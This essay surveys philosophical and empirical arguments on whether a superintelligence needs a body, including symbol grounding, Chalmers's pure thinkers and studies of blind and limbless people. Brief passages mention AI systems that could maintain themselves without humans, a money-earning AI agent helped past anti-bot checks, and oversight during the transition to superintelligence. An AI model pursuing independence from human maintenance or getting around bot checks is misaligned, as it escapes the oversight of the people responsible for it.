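# Does Superintelligence Need a Body, and Does Enhancement Begin with the Mind or the Body?

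## What does it mean to say that a superintelligence needs a body?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether such an intellect would need a physical body. The dispute is older than computers. Chalmers (2024) recounts in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Plato thought we can think before we have senses or a body, while Aristotle tied all human thought to images. A related question is whether the mind or the body improves first when people try to enhance themselves or engineers try to enhance machines. Much of the disagreement on both questions arises because writers use the same words differently, especially "body".

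The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in practically every field, from creative scientific work to social skills and general wisdom. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. The intellect could run on one digital computer, a network of computers, or brain tissue grown in a dish, and Bostrom left open whether it is conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and do far worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation.

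Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* keeps nearly the same definition and describes five routes to superintelligence. The online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it), and networks and organisations. To emulate a brain, Bostrom writes in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, technicians would preserve it, slice it thinly, photograph the slices through microscopes, reconstruct the map of its connections and run the result on a computer.

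These candidates differ in whether they have a body. An enhanced brain sits in a human body, an emulated brain has lost the body it once had, and a network of computers never had one. A mind's speed also affects what kind of body would suit it. A mind that worked like a human one but much faster would find the outside world very slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a later part of the same study guide, notes that such a mind might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual environment. A human-sized robot body could hinder it more than help it.

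In December 2026 the question no longer concerns only hypothetical systems. The strongest public AI models are not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because they still fall short of people in some fields. But they work as agents, alone or in large teams, and can do all of their work without a robot. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

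### Four things that "body" can mean

Whether a language model running in a data centre has a body depends on what "body" means. Such a model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and that answers typed questions. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, found six notions of embodiment in the research literature, ranging from some loose enough to include a rock to some that only living things satisfy. Four senses of "body" matter most for the question of superintelligence.

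In the loosest sense, a body is the hardware a mind runs on, such as neurons or chips. The language model has a body in this sense, since it runs on racks of processors. Some well-known statements in favour of embodiment, read literally, require no more than this. Ziemke quotes the roboticists Pfeifer and Scheier, who wrote in 1999 that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body". Every program that has ever run had a physical instantiation, and Ziemke remarks that chairs and tables have one too. If "body" means only hardware, a superintelligence trivially needs one. The model is less closely tied to its hardware than a person is to their brain, since its operators can copy it to another building or run thousands of copies at once.

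A body can also be an interface: a set of channels through which a system takes in its surroundings and changes them, whether those surroundings are physical or not. Ziemke reports an attempt by Quick and colleagues in 1999 to make this exact. Call the system X and its environment E. X is embodied in E if, at every time when both exist,

- some of the possible states of E can disturb the state of X, and
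- some of the possible states of X can disturb the state of E.

A language model passes a test of embodiment that requires only that a system and its environment affect each other. A typed question changes the numbers the network computes, and the answer changes what appears on the user's screen. If its operators also let it open files, run programs and browse the internet, it becomes a digital agent, a program that perceives and acts in a software environment without a robot body.

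A granite outcrop in Antarctica also counts as embodied under the definition by Quick and colleagues, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. They gave this example themselves, and it illustrates a general complaint by Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, that nobody seems able to define embodiment without including trivial cases. Riegler proposes, as Ziemke quotes it, that a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed. This excludes the rock but includes computer programs that organised themselves rather than simply following an explicit design. A language model arguably meets the condition, because its skill with text came from training on text and not from rules that a programmer wrote.

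Whether such an interface gives a model senses depends partly on how we define sensing. Chalmers distinguishes three elements: input from outside, rich sensory experience, and a picture-like or analogue form of representation. If any one is enough, typed text counts as a sense. Someone who thinks sensing requires experience will say that the model probably has no senses, or that nobody knows whether it does.

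In its narrower, everyday sense, "body" means the physical form of a robot or animal, with sensors and moving parts through which a mind perceives and acts in the world. Embodiment proper means having a body of this kind. Although the data centre is physical, the language model inside it lacks such a body because it does not perceive or act on its physical surroundings. Engineers could give it one by connecting it to cameras and a robot arm.

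Some researchers think a body must be more than an arbitrary set of sensors and motors, because its shape can do some of the processing that a mind would otherwise have to do. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, that Lund, Webb and Hallam used in 1998 to imitate the way crickets find each other by sound. The robot looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, and that spacing alone reduced the processing it needed to respond to the right sound frequencies.

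In the strictest sense, a body is a living one that must keep itself alive. The biologists Maturana and Varela called such systems autopoietic, or self-producing, because their processes continually produce the parts that carry out those processes. An organism makes its own skin cells, whereas a robot's gripper is made in a factory. The language model also lacks a self-producing body, since technicians replace its failed chips and a power company supplies its electricity. Ziemke thought in 2003 that only biological organisms had bodies of this kind, though he did not rule out artificial ones, perhaps made from self-repairing materials.

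The model has a body if "body" means hardware or an interface, but not if it means a robot or animal body, or a living one. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the data centre and still disagree about whether the model is "disembodied".

### Four claims about needing one

"Needs" is as ambiguous as "body". A system might need a body to become superintelligent, to keep learning afterward, to act on the world, or to survive. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, although a person can consistently accept some and reject the others.

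The emulated brain shows that a mind might need a body to become intelligent without needing one to keep learning. The person whose brain it was learned to see, walk and talk with a living body. Even if all of this was indispensable, it would not follow that the emulation, now running on chips and receiving text, needs a robot to learn chemistry. Chalmers makes the same distinction in the thesis he examines, that thinking requires *having had* the capacity to sense, which allows that a being could lose its senses and still think.

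One can accept that a mind must sense the world to become intelligent and still think that giving it senses is a small engineering job. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that anyone who builds a superintelligence by imitating the brain must supply a rich stream of sensory input. He thought that video cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already provide this, with robot limbs and a speaker if the system had to interact. He thought the hard part was the initial structure of the network.

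Somebody else might hold the reverse combination: text is enough to carry a system past the best human mathematicians and programmers, but it would then have to run physical experiments to learn anything new about, say, materials or diseases. This person denies that a body is necessary at the start and affirms that it is necessary later. (Bostrom's definition makes the position a little awkward, because a system that knows no more than the textbooks about materials may not yet exceed people in practically every field.)

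The difference between acting on the physical world and surviving in it without people is clearest in the work of Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the development of AI. Cotra considers AI systems that beat the best human experts at every task one can do remotely on a computer. According to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, a forum summary of an interview, such systems could act on the physical world by using human physical labour to build robots. Surviving without people would be much harder. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them, so that the AI population could maintain itself and keep growing if a plague killed every human. An AI system could therefore be superintelligent and have great influence over the physical world,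 yet eventually stop working without people to maintain it.

An agent can act without being able to survive alone, just as people act every day without being able to grow their own food. Surviving alone does require acting, because something has to do the repairs.

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) name embodiment as one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness, and hold that chatbots lack it. They give two reasons for including it, which are easily confused. The first is that a body creates needs for resources, and those needs drive behaviour. This reason concerns motivation and best fits a living body. The second is that a body limits how an agent can learn about its surroundings and supplies it with ground truths. This reason concerns learning, and a networked camera or thermometer might be enough. Neither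 reason, as it stands, requires a humanoid robot. A few pages earlier, Pothos and Widdows also hope for a notion of intelligence broad enough to include agents with no embodiment. Perhaps they mean that human-like intelligence needs a body and that other kinds may not. That would be reasonable, but it differs from the claim that intelligence as such requires embodiment.

Someone who argues from people to machines can similarly mistake a claim about humans for a claim about all thinkers. Chalmers separates the thesis that *humans* cannot think without ever having sensed from the thesis that *nothing* can. He notes that Aquinas accepted the first but rejected the second, because he believed that angels think without senses. The word "needs" is also ambiguous. "It needs a body" may mean that a superintelligence is impossible without one, or only that it would be slower and more expensive.

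### Improving minds and improving bodies

Cognitive enhancement raises mental abilities such as reasoning, memory or learning speed above their usual level. Bodily enhancement does the same for physical abilities such as strength, endurance, health or lifespan. The type of enhancement depends on which ability improves, not on where the intervention happens. A pill that sharpens attention is therefore a cognitive enhancement even though it travels through the blood, and a brain implant that steadies a surgeon's hand is mostly a bodily one.

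Many enhancements improve both the mind and the body. If a drug restored deep sleep to a woman who had slept badly for ten years, she might remember more of what she reads, reason better in the afternoon, run further and fall ill less often. Her mind and body would both have improved from her own usual level, though some people would call this treatment and keep "enhancement" for gains beyond normal health. Since both improvements have the same cause, the question of which the drug enhanced first may have no useful answer.

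In machines, cognitive improvements, such as a better language model, are easier to tell apart from bodily ones, such as a better robot hand.

The word "first" can refer to time, importance or causation. Bostrom's article in The Conversation has an example that involves only time. Machines already had superhuman strength, speed and stamina when he wrote it, and he expected superhuman intelligence to follow one day. For machines, the body came first, but cranes and locomotives didn't make computers clever, and strength isn't more important than intelligence just because it arrived earlier.

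In the same article, Bostrom describes how human enhancement could both precede machine superintelligence and help bring it about. He suggests that perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence would begin by enhancing human cognition, for instance through genetic engineering. Smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake humanity sooner. He favours this path anyway because more competent people would then oversee the change. But he puts the ultimate limits of machine intelligence far beyond those of any biological brain, however much people improve it, so human enhancement is not the more important of the two if importance means how far each kind of mind could go.

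## Does thinking require a body?

Most arguments that thinking requires a body start from the meaning of words, the control of movement or the need to stay alive. They then add a premise that connects this starting point to having a body, and that premise is usually the one to doubt.

### How symbols get their meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He defined a symbol system as a set of tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a digital computer, that explicit rules combine based only on the tokens' shapes. A programmer may read the tokens as standing for horses or bank balances, but the rules would work the same way if nobody did. Grounding connects symbols to the things outside them that give them meaning, and a pure symbol system has no grounding of its own.

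Harnad uses the example of a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds only more Chinese words, and looking those up leads only to more symbols. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard, though cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages, helped by their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks learning Chinese as a first language this way would be impossible, and a purely symbolic mind would face that task.

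His remedy was to ground names in the senses. The system first forms analogue copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses project onto a retina. It then learns to filter these copies for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and it connects the name "horse" to the filter's output. Once it has enough grounded names, it can learn others from sentences alone. For example, a system that can pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the sentence "A zebra is a horse with stripes."

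As an argument for a body, this needs three premises:

1. A symbol means something to a system only if the system can connect it to something other than more symbols.
2. Thinking requires symbols, or something like them, that mean something to the thinker.
3. Only senses or a body can make the connection.

Only the last premise involves the body, and Harnad's remedy only partly supports that premise. The remedy requires sensors and a network that learns categories, but it doesn't obviously require limbs or a metabolism.

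Harnad was also writing about rule-based AI. He denied that neural networks were symbol systems, and wanted to use them to link names to sensory input. Today's language models are neural networks, but they learn largely from text, so it isn't obvious whether his argument applies to them. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made a version that does apply. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers use expressions to convey. *M* contains every pair (*e*, *i*) in which *e* can serve the intent *i*, and to understand *e* is to recover *i*. A model that learns only from text is given the *e* of each pair but never the *i*, and they argue that no amount of text could teach it how the two match.

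In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and one day cuts the line and poses as one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. When the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, the octopus can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no idea what she means. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

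Language models have improved a great deal since then. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites work in which models passed the Turing test, meaning that judges in a typed conversation could not reliably tell them from people. Bender and Koller could answer that these models no longer learn from form alone, since developers also train them on people's judgements of their replies and connect them to tools. Their principle could then still be true, but it wouldn't apply to the systems now in use.

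Bender and Koller already accepted in their 2020 paper that what a speaker means can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without seeing what any program does, and they say it could not work out how to execute one. But some of that code consists of unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. They grant that a model equipped to recognise these tests would have partial grounding. An agent that runs the program on a computer and reads the result has rather more, so language about software can be grounded without a body.

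Harnad has not changed his mind. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports his more recent view that training a model on pictures only replaces the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-to-image one, because the images are also just statistics to the model. It is hard to see what would meet this demand for grounding, since a retina also turns light into a code and nerve cells signal in all-or-nothing spikes. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain why coded input from an eye can ground a word when coded input from a camera cannot.

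### Robots without inner models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to symbolic AI for a different reason, because he thought most intelligent behaviour needed no symbols. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks gave them many simple control systems running side by side, each of which linked perception directly to action. In a conventional design, one part of the program builds a model of the room and another part uses it to plan.

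Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, uses an imaginary insect that eats sugar and has slow predators to explain how this works. Separate modules make it feed, move, run away and stop short. When something looms in front of it, the stopping module's signal overrides the others. The insect's wiring fixes the order of its goals in advance, so it only seems to choose among them, and it never predicts the effects of its actions. It also needs no stored map, because it can look again whenever it needs to know where something is.

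Kirsh takes Brooks's challenge to be that perhaps 97% of human activity is perception guiding action. If so, the argument for embodiment is roughly that nobody will understand the small remainder, such as chess and mathematics, without first understanding how perception guides action, so research on intelligence has to start with creatures that move about in the world.

Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount can be done without thought. A jigsaw puzzle, for instance, takes more looking than thinking, because the shapes of the pieces determine where they go. But he argues that creatures with concepts can do much that insects cannot. To have the concept *red* is to grasp what red things share and to be able to consider whether some other object, perhaps one out of sight, might be red too. That ability allows a creature to recall similar cases, take advice, and imagine what would happen if things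 were different. Using concepts need not be slow, since a speaker picks among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, and concepts of some kind must be involved. Some work in Brooks's own programme soon used representations, expectations, plans and goals, as he reported in *New Approaches to Robotics*.

Even if Brooks was right about inner models, it would not follow that an agent must perceive and act physically. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed "softbots", digital agents that work in real software such as the UNIX operating system. Like a robot, a softbot has to plan with incomplete information and revise its plans as it goes, but its makers don't have to deal with wheels and cameras. Etzioni concluded that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for someone who insists on studying complete agents in real environments.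 The claim about order has also held up poorly, since engineers have built agents that do long programming jobs without first understanding the other 97%.

### The argument from life

The biologists Maturana and Varela went further than Brooks and described living itself as a process of cognition. The neurologist Antonio Damasio tied reason to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps conditions such as temperature and blood chemistry within survivable limits. He proposed, in his somatic marker hypothesis, that signals from the body influence decisions in the frontal lobes. His evidence, as Bakshi summarises it, includes patients who still reason logically but have lost access to these signals and make systematically poor decisions.

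*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* applies this line of thought to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. It treats embodiment as a condition of dependence. An organism depends on its surroundings, so they matter to it, and a machine would need the same dependence to have an organism's autonomy. The essay adds that engineers may be unable to create this dependence and, if they did, might be unable to control the result.

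The argument has three premises: a thinker must find some outcomes better than others, outcomes can be better or worse only for something that has to work to stay in existence, and only a self-maintaining body has to do that work. Ma and Narayanan reject the second premise. They see survival as simply a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and think another sufficiently complex goal could require as much intelligence. Every existing intelligent agent got its goals from staying alive, but this does not show that goals must come from survival.

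A chess program beats people at chess even though nothing matters to it. A defender of the argument may be right that a goal installed by engineers belongs to the engineers, and that nothing is at stake for the machine itself, but this doesn't settle how well the machine can reason. Damasio's patients don't settle it either. They show that human decisions rely on bodily signals, but their logical reasoning survived the loss of those signals. A machine might also get its sense of better and worse from some other signal.

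### Minds that have never sensed anything

If even one possible mind could think without ever having sensed anything, then thinking requires neither senses nor a body. Chalmers argues that such minds, which he calls pure thinkers, are possible. The philosopher Avicenna described a similar case in the eleventh century, a "floating man" who comes into existence fully formed, hanging in empty space with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm that he exists. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. A pure thinker has never had any senses, including bodily sensation, and cannot even picture things. As an example, Chalmers suggests imagining an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

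Chalmers argues that such a system is possible because we can conceive of it without apparent contradiction. On his view, this kind of conceivability implies possibility unless there is a reason to reject the inference, and he looks for such a reason but finds none.

The most serious argument that thinking requires senses would be that thinking has a hidden essence. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and scientists might likewise discover that all real thinking involves some underlying state that requires senses. An AI system without that state would only do something that resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so tied to humans, and he says that schminking would in many ways be as good as thinking.

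He then goes through the theories that might supply such an essence. According to some, concepts consist partly of sensory material; according to others, thought depends partly on the thinker's environment, tools, body or movements. He finds a good case that each claim holds for *some* thoughts, but a poor case that it holds for *all* thoughts. The concept *red* probably has a sensory ingredient, for example, but the concept *two* probably doesn't. Even the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who argued that abstract human concepts have a sensory basis, granted that AI systems might have concepts without one.

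The strength of this argument depends on how reliably conceivability shows possibility. Someone might think they can conceive of a pure thinker only because they have overlooked what makes it impossible, and Chalmers says his quick arguments are far from conclusive. Even if a pure thinker could exist, the ability to think may need senses to develop. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never come to think. He imagines his pure thinker already fully formed, so the argument doesn't show how anyone could build or teach one.

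He also sets limits on what a pure thinker could think about. It could have thoughts about itself, logic, numbers, causes and truth. It could form scientific hypotheses, such as that there are three quantities related by a certain law. It could not fully grasp the concepts *red*, *painful* or *loud*, or know how to ride a bicycle, and its idea of space would be mathematical. It could not pick out an object in view as "that one there". It arguably could not think about Barack Obama or water either, since nothing links it to them, although it might form a description that happened to fit them.

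Language removes some of these limits, though the thinker still can't fully grasp *red*. If the thinker can also read and write, sentences about Obama link it to him, because the people who wrote them were in touch with him through some chain. This answers the premise that only senses can connect a symbol to the world, since other people's senses may provide part of the connection.

Chalmers has two replies to the claim that language models can't think because they can't sense. First, the models may have a sense, if receiving text counts as one. Second, thinking doesn't require sensing, as pure thinkers show. He considers the second reply clearer. Neither reply is meant to show that language models think, since they might be unable to for other reasons, such as lacking consciousness.

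The missing concepts may matter less for a superintelligence than one would expect. Chalmers borrows a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees red, she gains an experience and a concept. But if she was already an ideal reasoner, it isn't clear that she can now answer any question she couldn't answer before. In his debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He claims that good performance on cognitive tasks doesn't need sensory grounding, which experiments on language models can partly test.

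### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan take a middle position, agreeing with Harnad that grounding is necessary but disagreeing about what can supply it. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. A server has that too, but they reply that a program's results don't depend on which computer runs it. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four properties, and ask whether each requires grounding or a body.

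| Property | What it needs | Why a body is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Grounding, so that the agent can rank some states above others | The ranking can refer to things in a digital environment |
| Prediction | Neither grounding nor a body | Language models predict text well from its statistics |
| Understanding of causes | Grounding and interaction | An agent can learn what its actions change in any environment with consistent rules |
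| Learning from experience | Grounding, and a way of moving toward better states | Programs reached superhuman play in chess and Go by trial and error |

They illustrate the result with a language model that runs on a server, stores its memories in files, writes its own tools and browses the internet. Its task is to earn a certain sum in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best.

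Much of this depends on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan chose the four properties by looking at five established definitions and arguing that an agent with all four properties would satisfy each definition. They set aside emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of *human* intelligence, and they accept that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent. Anyone persuaded by the argument from life would object that an agent that cares about nothing isn't intelligent, but the two sides would then be disagreeing about what the word "intelligence" means.

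Ma and Narayanan also conclude that a body is unnecessary because none of the properties "explicitly requires embodiment". This reasoning is weak, because a requirement can be implicit. Working systems such as the Go programs are stronger evidence, since they show that each property can appear without a body in some narrow setting. They leave open whether all four can appear together across the range of things people do. The money-making agent doesn't settle this, because it relies on the body, though not the ideas, of a cooperative human who transfers funds and gets past checks meant to keep bots out.

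They concede more than the title suggests. They expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to build. They also say that a system could in principle learn physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects behave, from pictures and sound, but that this would be extremely inefficient and a body might be the only practical way. These concessions are consistent with their definition of intelligence, which doesn't require physical intuition. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is stricter, because an intellect that beats the best people in practically every field would have to beat engineers and surgeons at reasoning about physical things.

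None of this contradicts their thesis, since a body can be unnecessary for thinking and still be the easiest route to it. But the first concession now looks doubtful as a forecast of what would come first. The most capable AI agents of 2026 were developed from text and software, and robots did not reach that level before them.

### Every known example has a body

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Humans and animals, they write, are "the only agreed-upon examples we have of intelligent agents", and all of them have bodies. They add that complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of people, which suggests that human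 intelligence developed from controlling a body. Language models may already show *simulated* general intelligence, and embodiment may be what turns it into the actual kind.

Every known general intelligence evolved in a body. That is a good reason to study bodies, but it is weak evidence that a body is necessary. If general intelligence needs a body, every known example is certain to have one. If it doesn't, every example that evolved would almost certainly have one anyway, because natural selection works only on things that survive and reproduce and so could never have produced a bodiless mind. An observation that is about equally likely under both hypotheses should hardly change anyone's mind. Inferring necessity from these examples would also imply that intelligence needs carbon and cells, since they all have those too.

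Even Brooks gave a related warning in *Intelligence without Reason*. Evolution built animals from whatever parts had worked before, and he suspected that nervous systems are full of leftovers whose imitation "may be a distraction". The body could be essential to intelligence or incidental to it, and we can't tell which from examples that all have bodies.

Limiting the sample to "agreed-upon" cases also excludes language models, the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, because people disagree about whether they are intelligent. Yet the sample is supposed to help resolve that disagreement. Fellous and colleagues also favour a broad definition of intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which more or less guarantees that intelligent things have bodies.

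Their position is also milder than it sounds in another respect, because their definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones. It requires sensors, actuators, a form with physical constraints and an identity that lasts through time, all of which a simulated creature in a simulated world could have. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, likewise count virtual environments. They do give a reason that doesn't depend on the sample, which is that a planner can't find a feasible route unless it understands such things as headroom and how much weight a floor will bear. But this leaves open whether the planner must get that knowledge through a body of its own. Much of their case concerns what would convince people. They doubt that most discerning researchers would accept a system as AGI until it had run a robot successfully in uncontrolled surroundings for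 a long time. They may be right about the researchers, but a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced that it does.

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, published the most recent of these arguments in July 2026. It makes the bolder claim that physical limits, the energy a brain uses and the coupling of senses to movement are "constitutive" of intelligence, meaning part of what it is. Bakshi acknowledges that some robots now have controlling networks that learn from real movements as well as from text and pictures, but objects that they learn in the wrong order. A child builds concepts such as *cup* and *gently* by handling things and later attaches words to them, while these robots take their concepts mainly from language and web images and add the handling afterwards.

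That order may be wrong for becoming like a person, but whether it is wrong for becoming intelligent is a separate question, as Bakshi partly admits. Because human intelligence is a sample of one, Bakshi accepts only constraints that would apply to any general intelligence, and concedes that the evidence so far does not rule out general intelligence without a body. Bakshi defends a more moderate claim, that bodily experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. This would constrain every general intelligence only if a substantial class of tasks depended on those structures and could not be done any other way.

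### Which argument would apply to a superintelligence?

Bostrom defines superintelligence by what an intellect can do. An argument for embodiment therefore applies to superintelligence only if it covers minds unlike ours and implies that a bodiless one would fail at something. Bakshi's moderate claim and the sample of known examples are evidence mainly about minds with a history like ours. The argument from life covers every possible thinker, but its usual conclusion is that a machine without a living body wouldn't really care or really think. A system that merely schminked, but did so better than every human scientist, would still meet Bostrom's definition.

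The symbol grounding argument, by contrast, applies to any system that uses symbols, however alien. Bender and Koller predict that a system without a link between words and things will eventually fail at tasks that depend on that link. If the argument is sound, even a superintelligence would need contact with something outside language. But a system that runs programs, reads laboratory instruments and asks people questions has such contact, even if it has never had limbs.

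## What do studies of disabled people and of language models show?

Some arguments for embodiment imply predictions about people. If understanding the word "glance" requires having glanced at something, someone who has never seen should not understand it. If reasoning grows out of handling objects, a child who has hardly ever held anything should reason badly. Studies of people born blind or without arms, and of children too weak to sit up, can test such predictions. These people all have bodies, so each study tests only the effect of lacking a particular sense or movement. Language models have no body in the everyday sense, but they differ from people in so many other ways that their failures are harder to explain.

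### What people born blind know about seeing

In 1985, the psychologists Landau and Gleitman described a blind four-year-old named Kelly who correctly applied "look" to her own hands and "see" to her mother's eyes. When told to look, she held out her hands. When asked to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. Her behaviour is hard to reconcile with the view of early educational psychologists, who called blind people's words for colour and light "verbalisms" because they thought the words meant nothing to the people using them.

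Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, measured how detailed this knowledge becomes in adults. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate 2,041 pairs of verbs for similarity of meaning, from 1 to 7. The task took each person six to eight hours over several weeks. Bedny and colleagues preferred ratings to definitions because people know much more about a word than they mention when defining it.

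They then compared both groups with 266 other sighted people recruited online. For verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", the blind group's average ratings correlated with the online group's at 0.81, and the sighted group's at 0.84. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two groups ranked all the pairs in the same order.) For verbs of light, such as "glow" and "twinkle", the correlations were 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. The blind group's ratings therefore differed from the online group's about as much as the sighted group's did. Blind participants distinguished brief looks from long ones, bright lights from dim ones, and steady lights from flickering ones.

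Bedny and colleagues think it unlikely that the blind participants were only reporting which words tend to occur together in other people's speech. Similarity ratings of this kind predict how people do on other tasks that use the same concepts, and blind people also use visual words sensibly in conversation. Brain scans show that the same regions are active when blind and sighted people draw conclusions from sentences about seeing.

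Colour is a harder case, since a blind person can't touch or hear it. A study that Bedny ran with Judy Kim and others found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to name an object's usual colour, but had a similar understanding of which kinds of object have a consistent colour. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the 20 blind participants called bananas yellow, while practically all of the 19 sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and neither expected this of two books. They made the same distinction for invented objects from an imaginary island, which nobody could have learned about beforehand. By contrast, Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021), a common intuition going back to John Locke is that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are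 yellow but have no deeper understanding of colour.

The blind participants also had sensible theories about colours they got wrong. For example, some said that polar bears are black to absorb heat in the cold, as Trott recounts in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Polar bears do have black skin under the fur.

Blind people lack some particular facts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. This is presumably because people rarely mention that bears are larger.

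These studies show that a person doesn't need sight to understand in detail what seeing involves or how colour works. They don't test whether blind people know what red looks like, which Chalmers thought a thinker without senses would miss. They also don't show that language alone would have been enough, since Kelly understood looking partly by comparing it with touch. The brain also adapts to blindness from birth. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind the occipital lobe, which normally handles vision, responds to language and may provide extra capacity for processing it. Taking vision away from an adult, or from a machine with a fixed design, might do more harm than blindness from birth.

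### Recognising movements one has never made

In the 1990s neuroscientists found cells in macaque brains, now called mirror neurons, that respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches someone else do it. One influential theory held that people recognise an action by covertly imitating it. On this theory, I know that you are playing the guitar because my own brain prepares the movements. If so, someone born without arms should find other people's arm movements hard to interpret.

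Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without normal arms and a comparison group of 27 people of similar age. Some of the eight had no arms, others had short stumps with a few fingers, and one had working hands attached close to the shoulders. In the first experiment, everyone watched clips of an actress miming 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors. Each clip began at a third of a second long and grew in steps until the viewer could name the action. The eight needed a median of 4.3 steps and the comparison group 4.7, so the eight did at least as well.

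The second experiment showed an actor as 12 moving dots, most of them at the joints. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions. The comparison group's medians were 14 and 17. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Both groups later named nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions themselves were familiar.

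In an earlier study with only five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that vision was enough even with such poor images. Testing the larger group changed their view, and they now think that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and that covert imitation helps when the match fails. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions efficiently even though they cannot make them.

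People born without arms may develop unusually good vision to compensate, though Vannuscorps and Caramazza see little evidence of this. Even then, the strong version of the theory would be wrong, because there would be another way to do the same task. But the results with the dots also show that lacking a body part can be a disadvantage that easy tests miss, since the ordinary videos alone would have revealed no difference.

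### Reasoning in children who can barely move

Children learn much about objects by picking them up, and Bakshi and others treat this handling as the basis of later concepts. Spinal muscular atrophy type 1 allows a fairly clean test of this view, because it destroys the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles but usually does not affect intelligence. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 children with the disease, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan. None had ever been able to sit up without support, and seven breathed through a tube in the windpipe.

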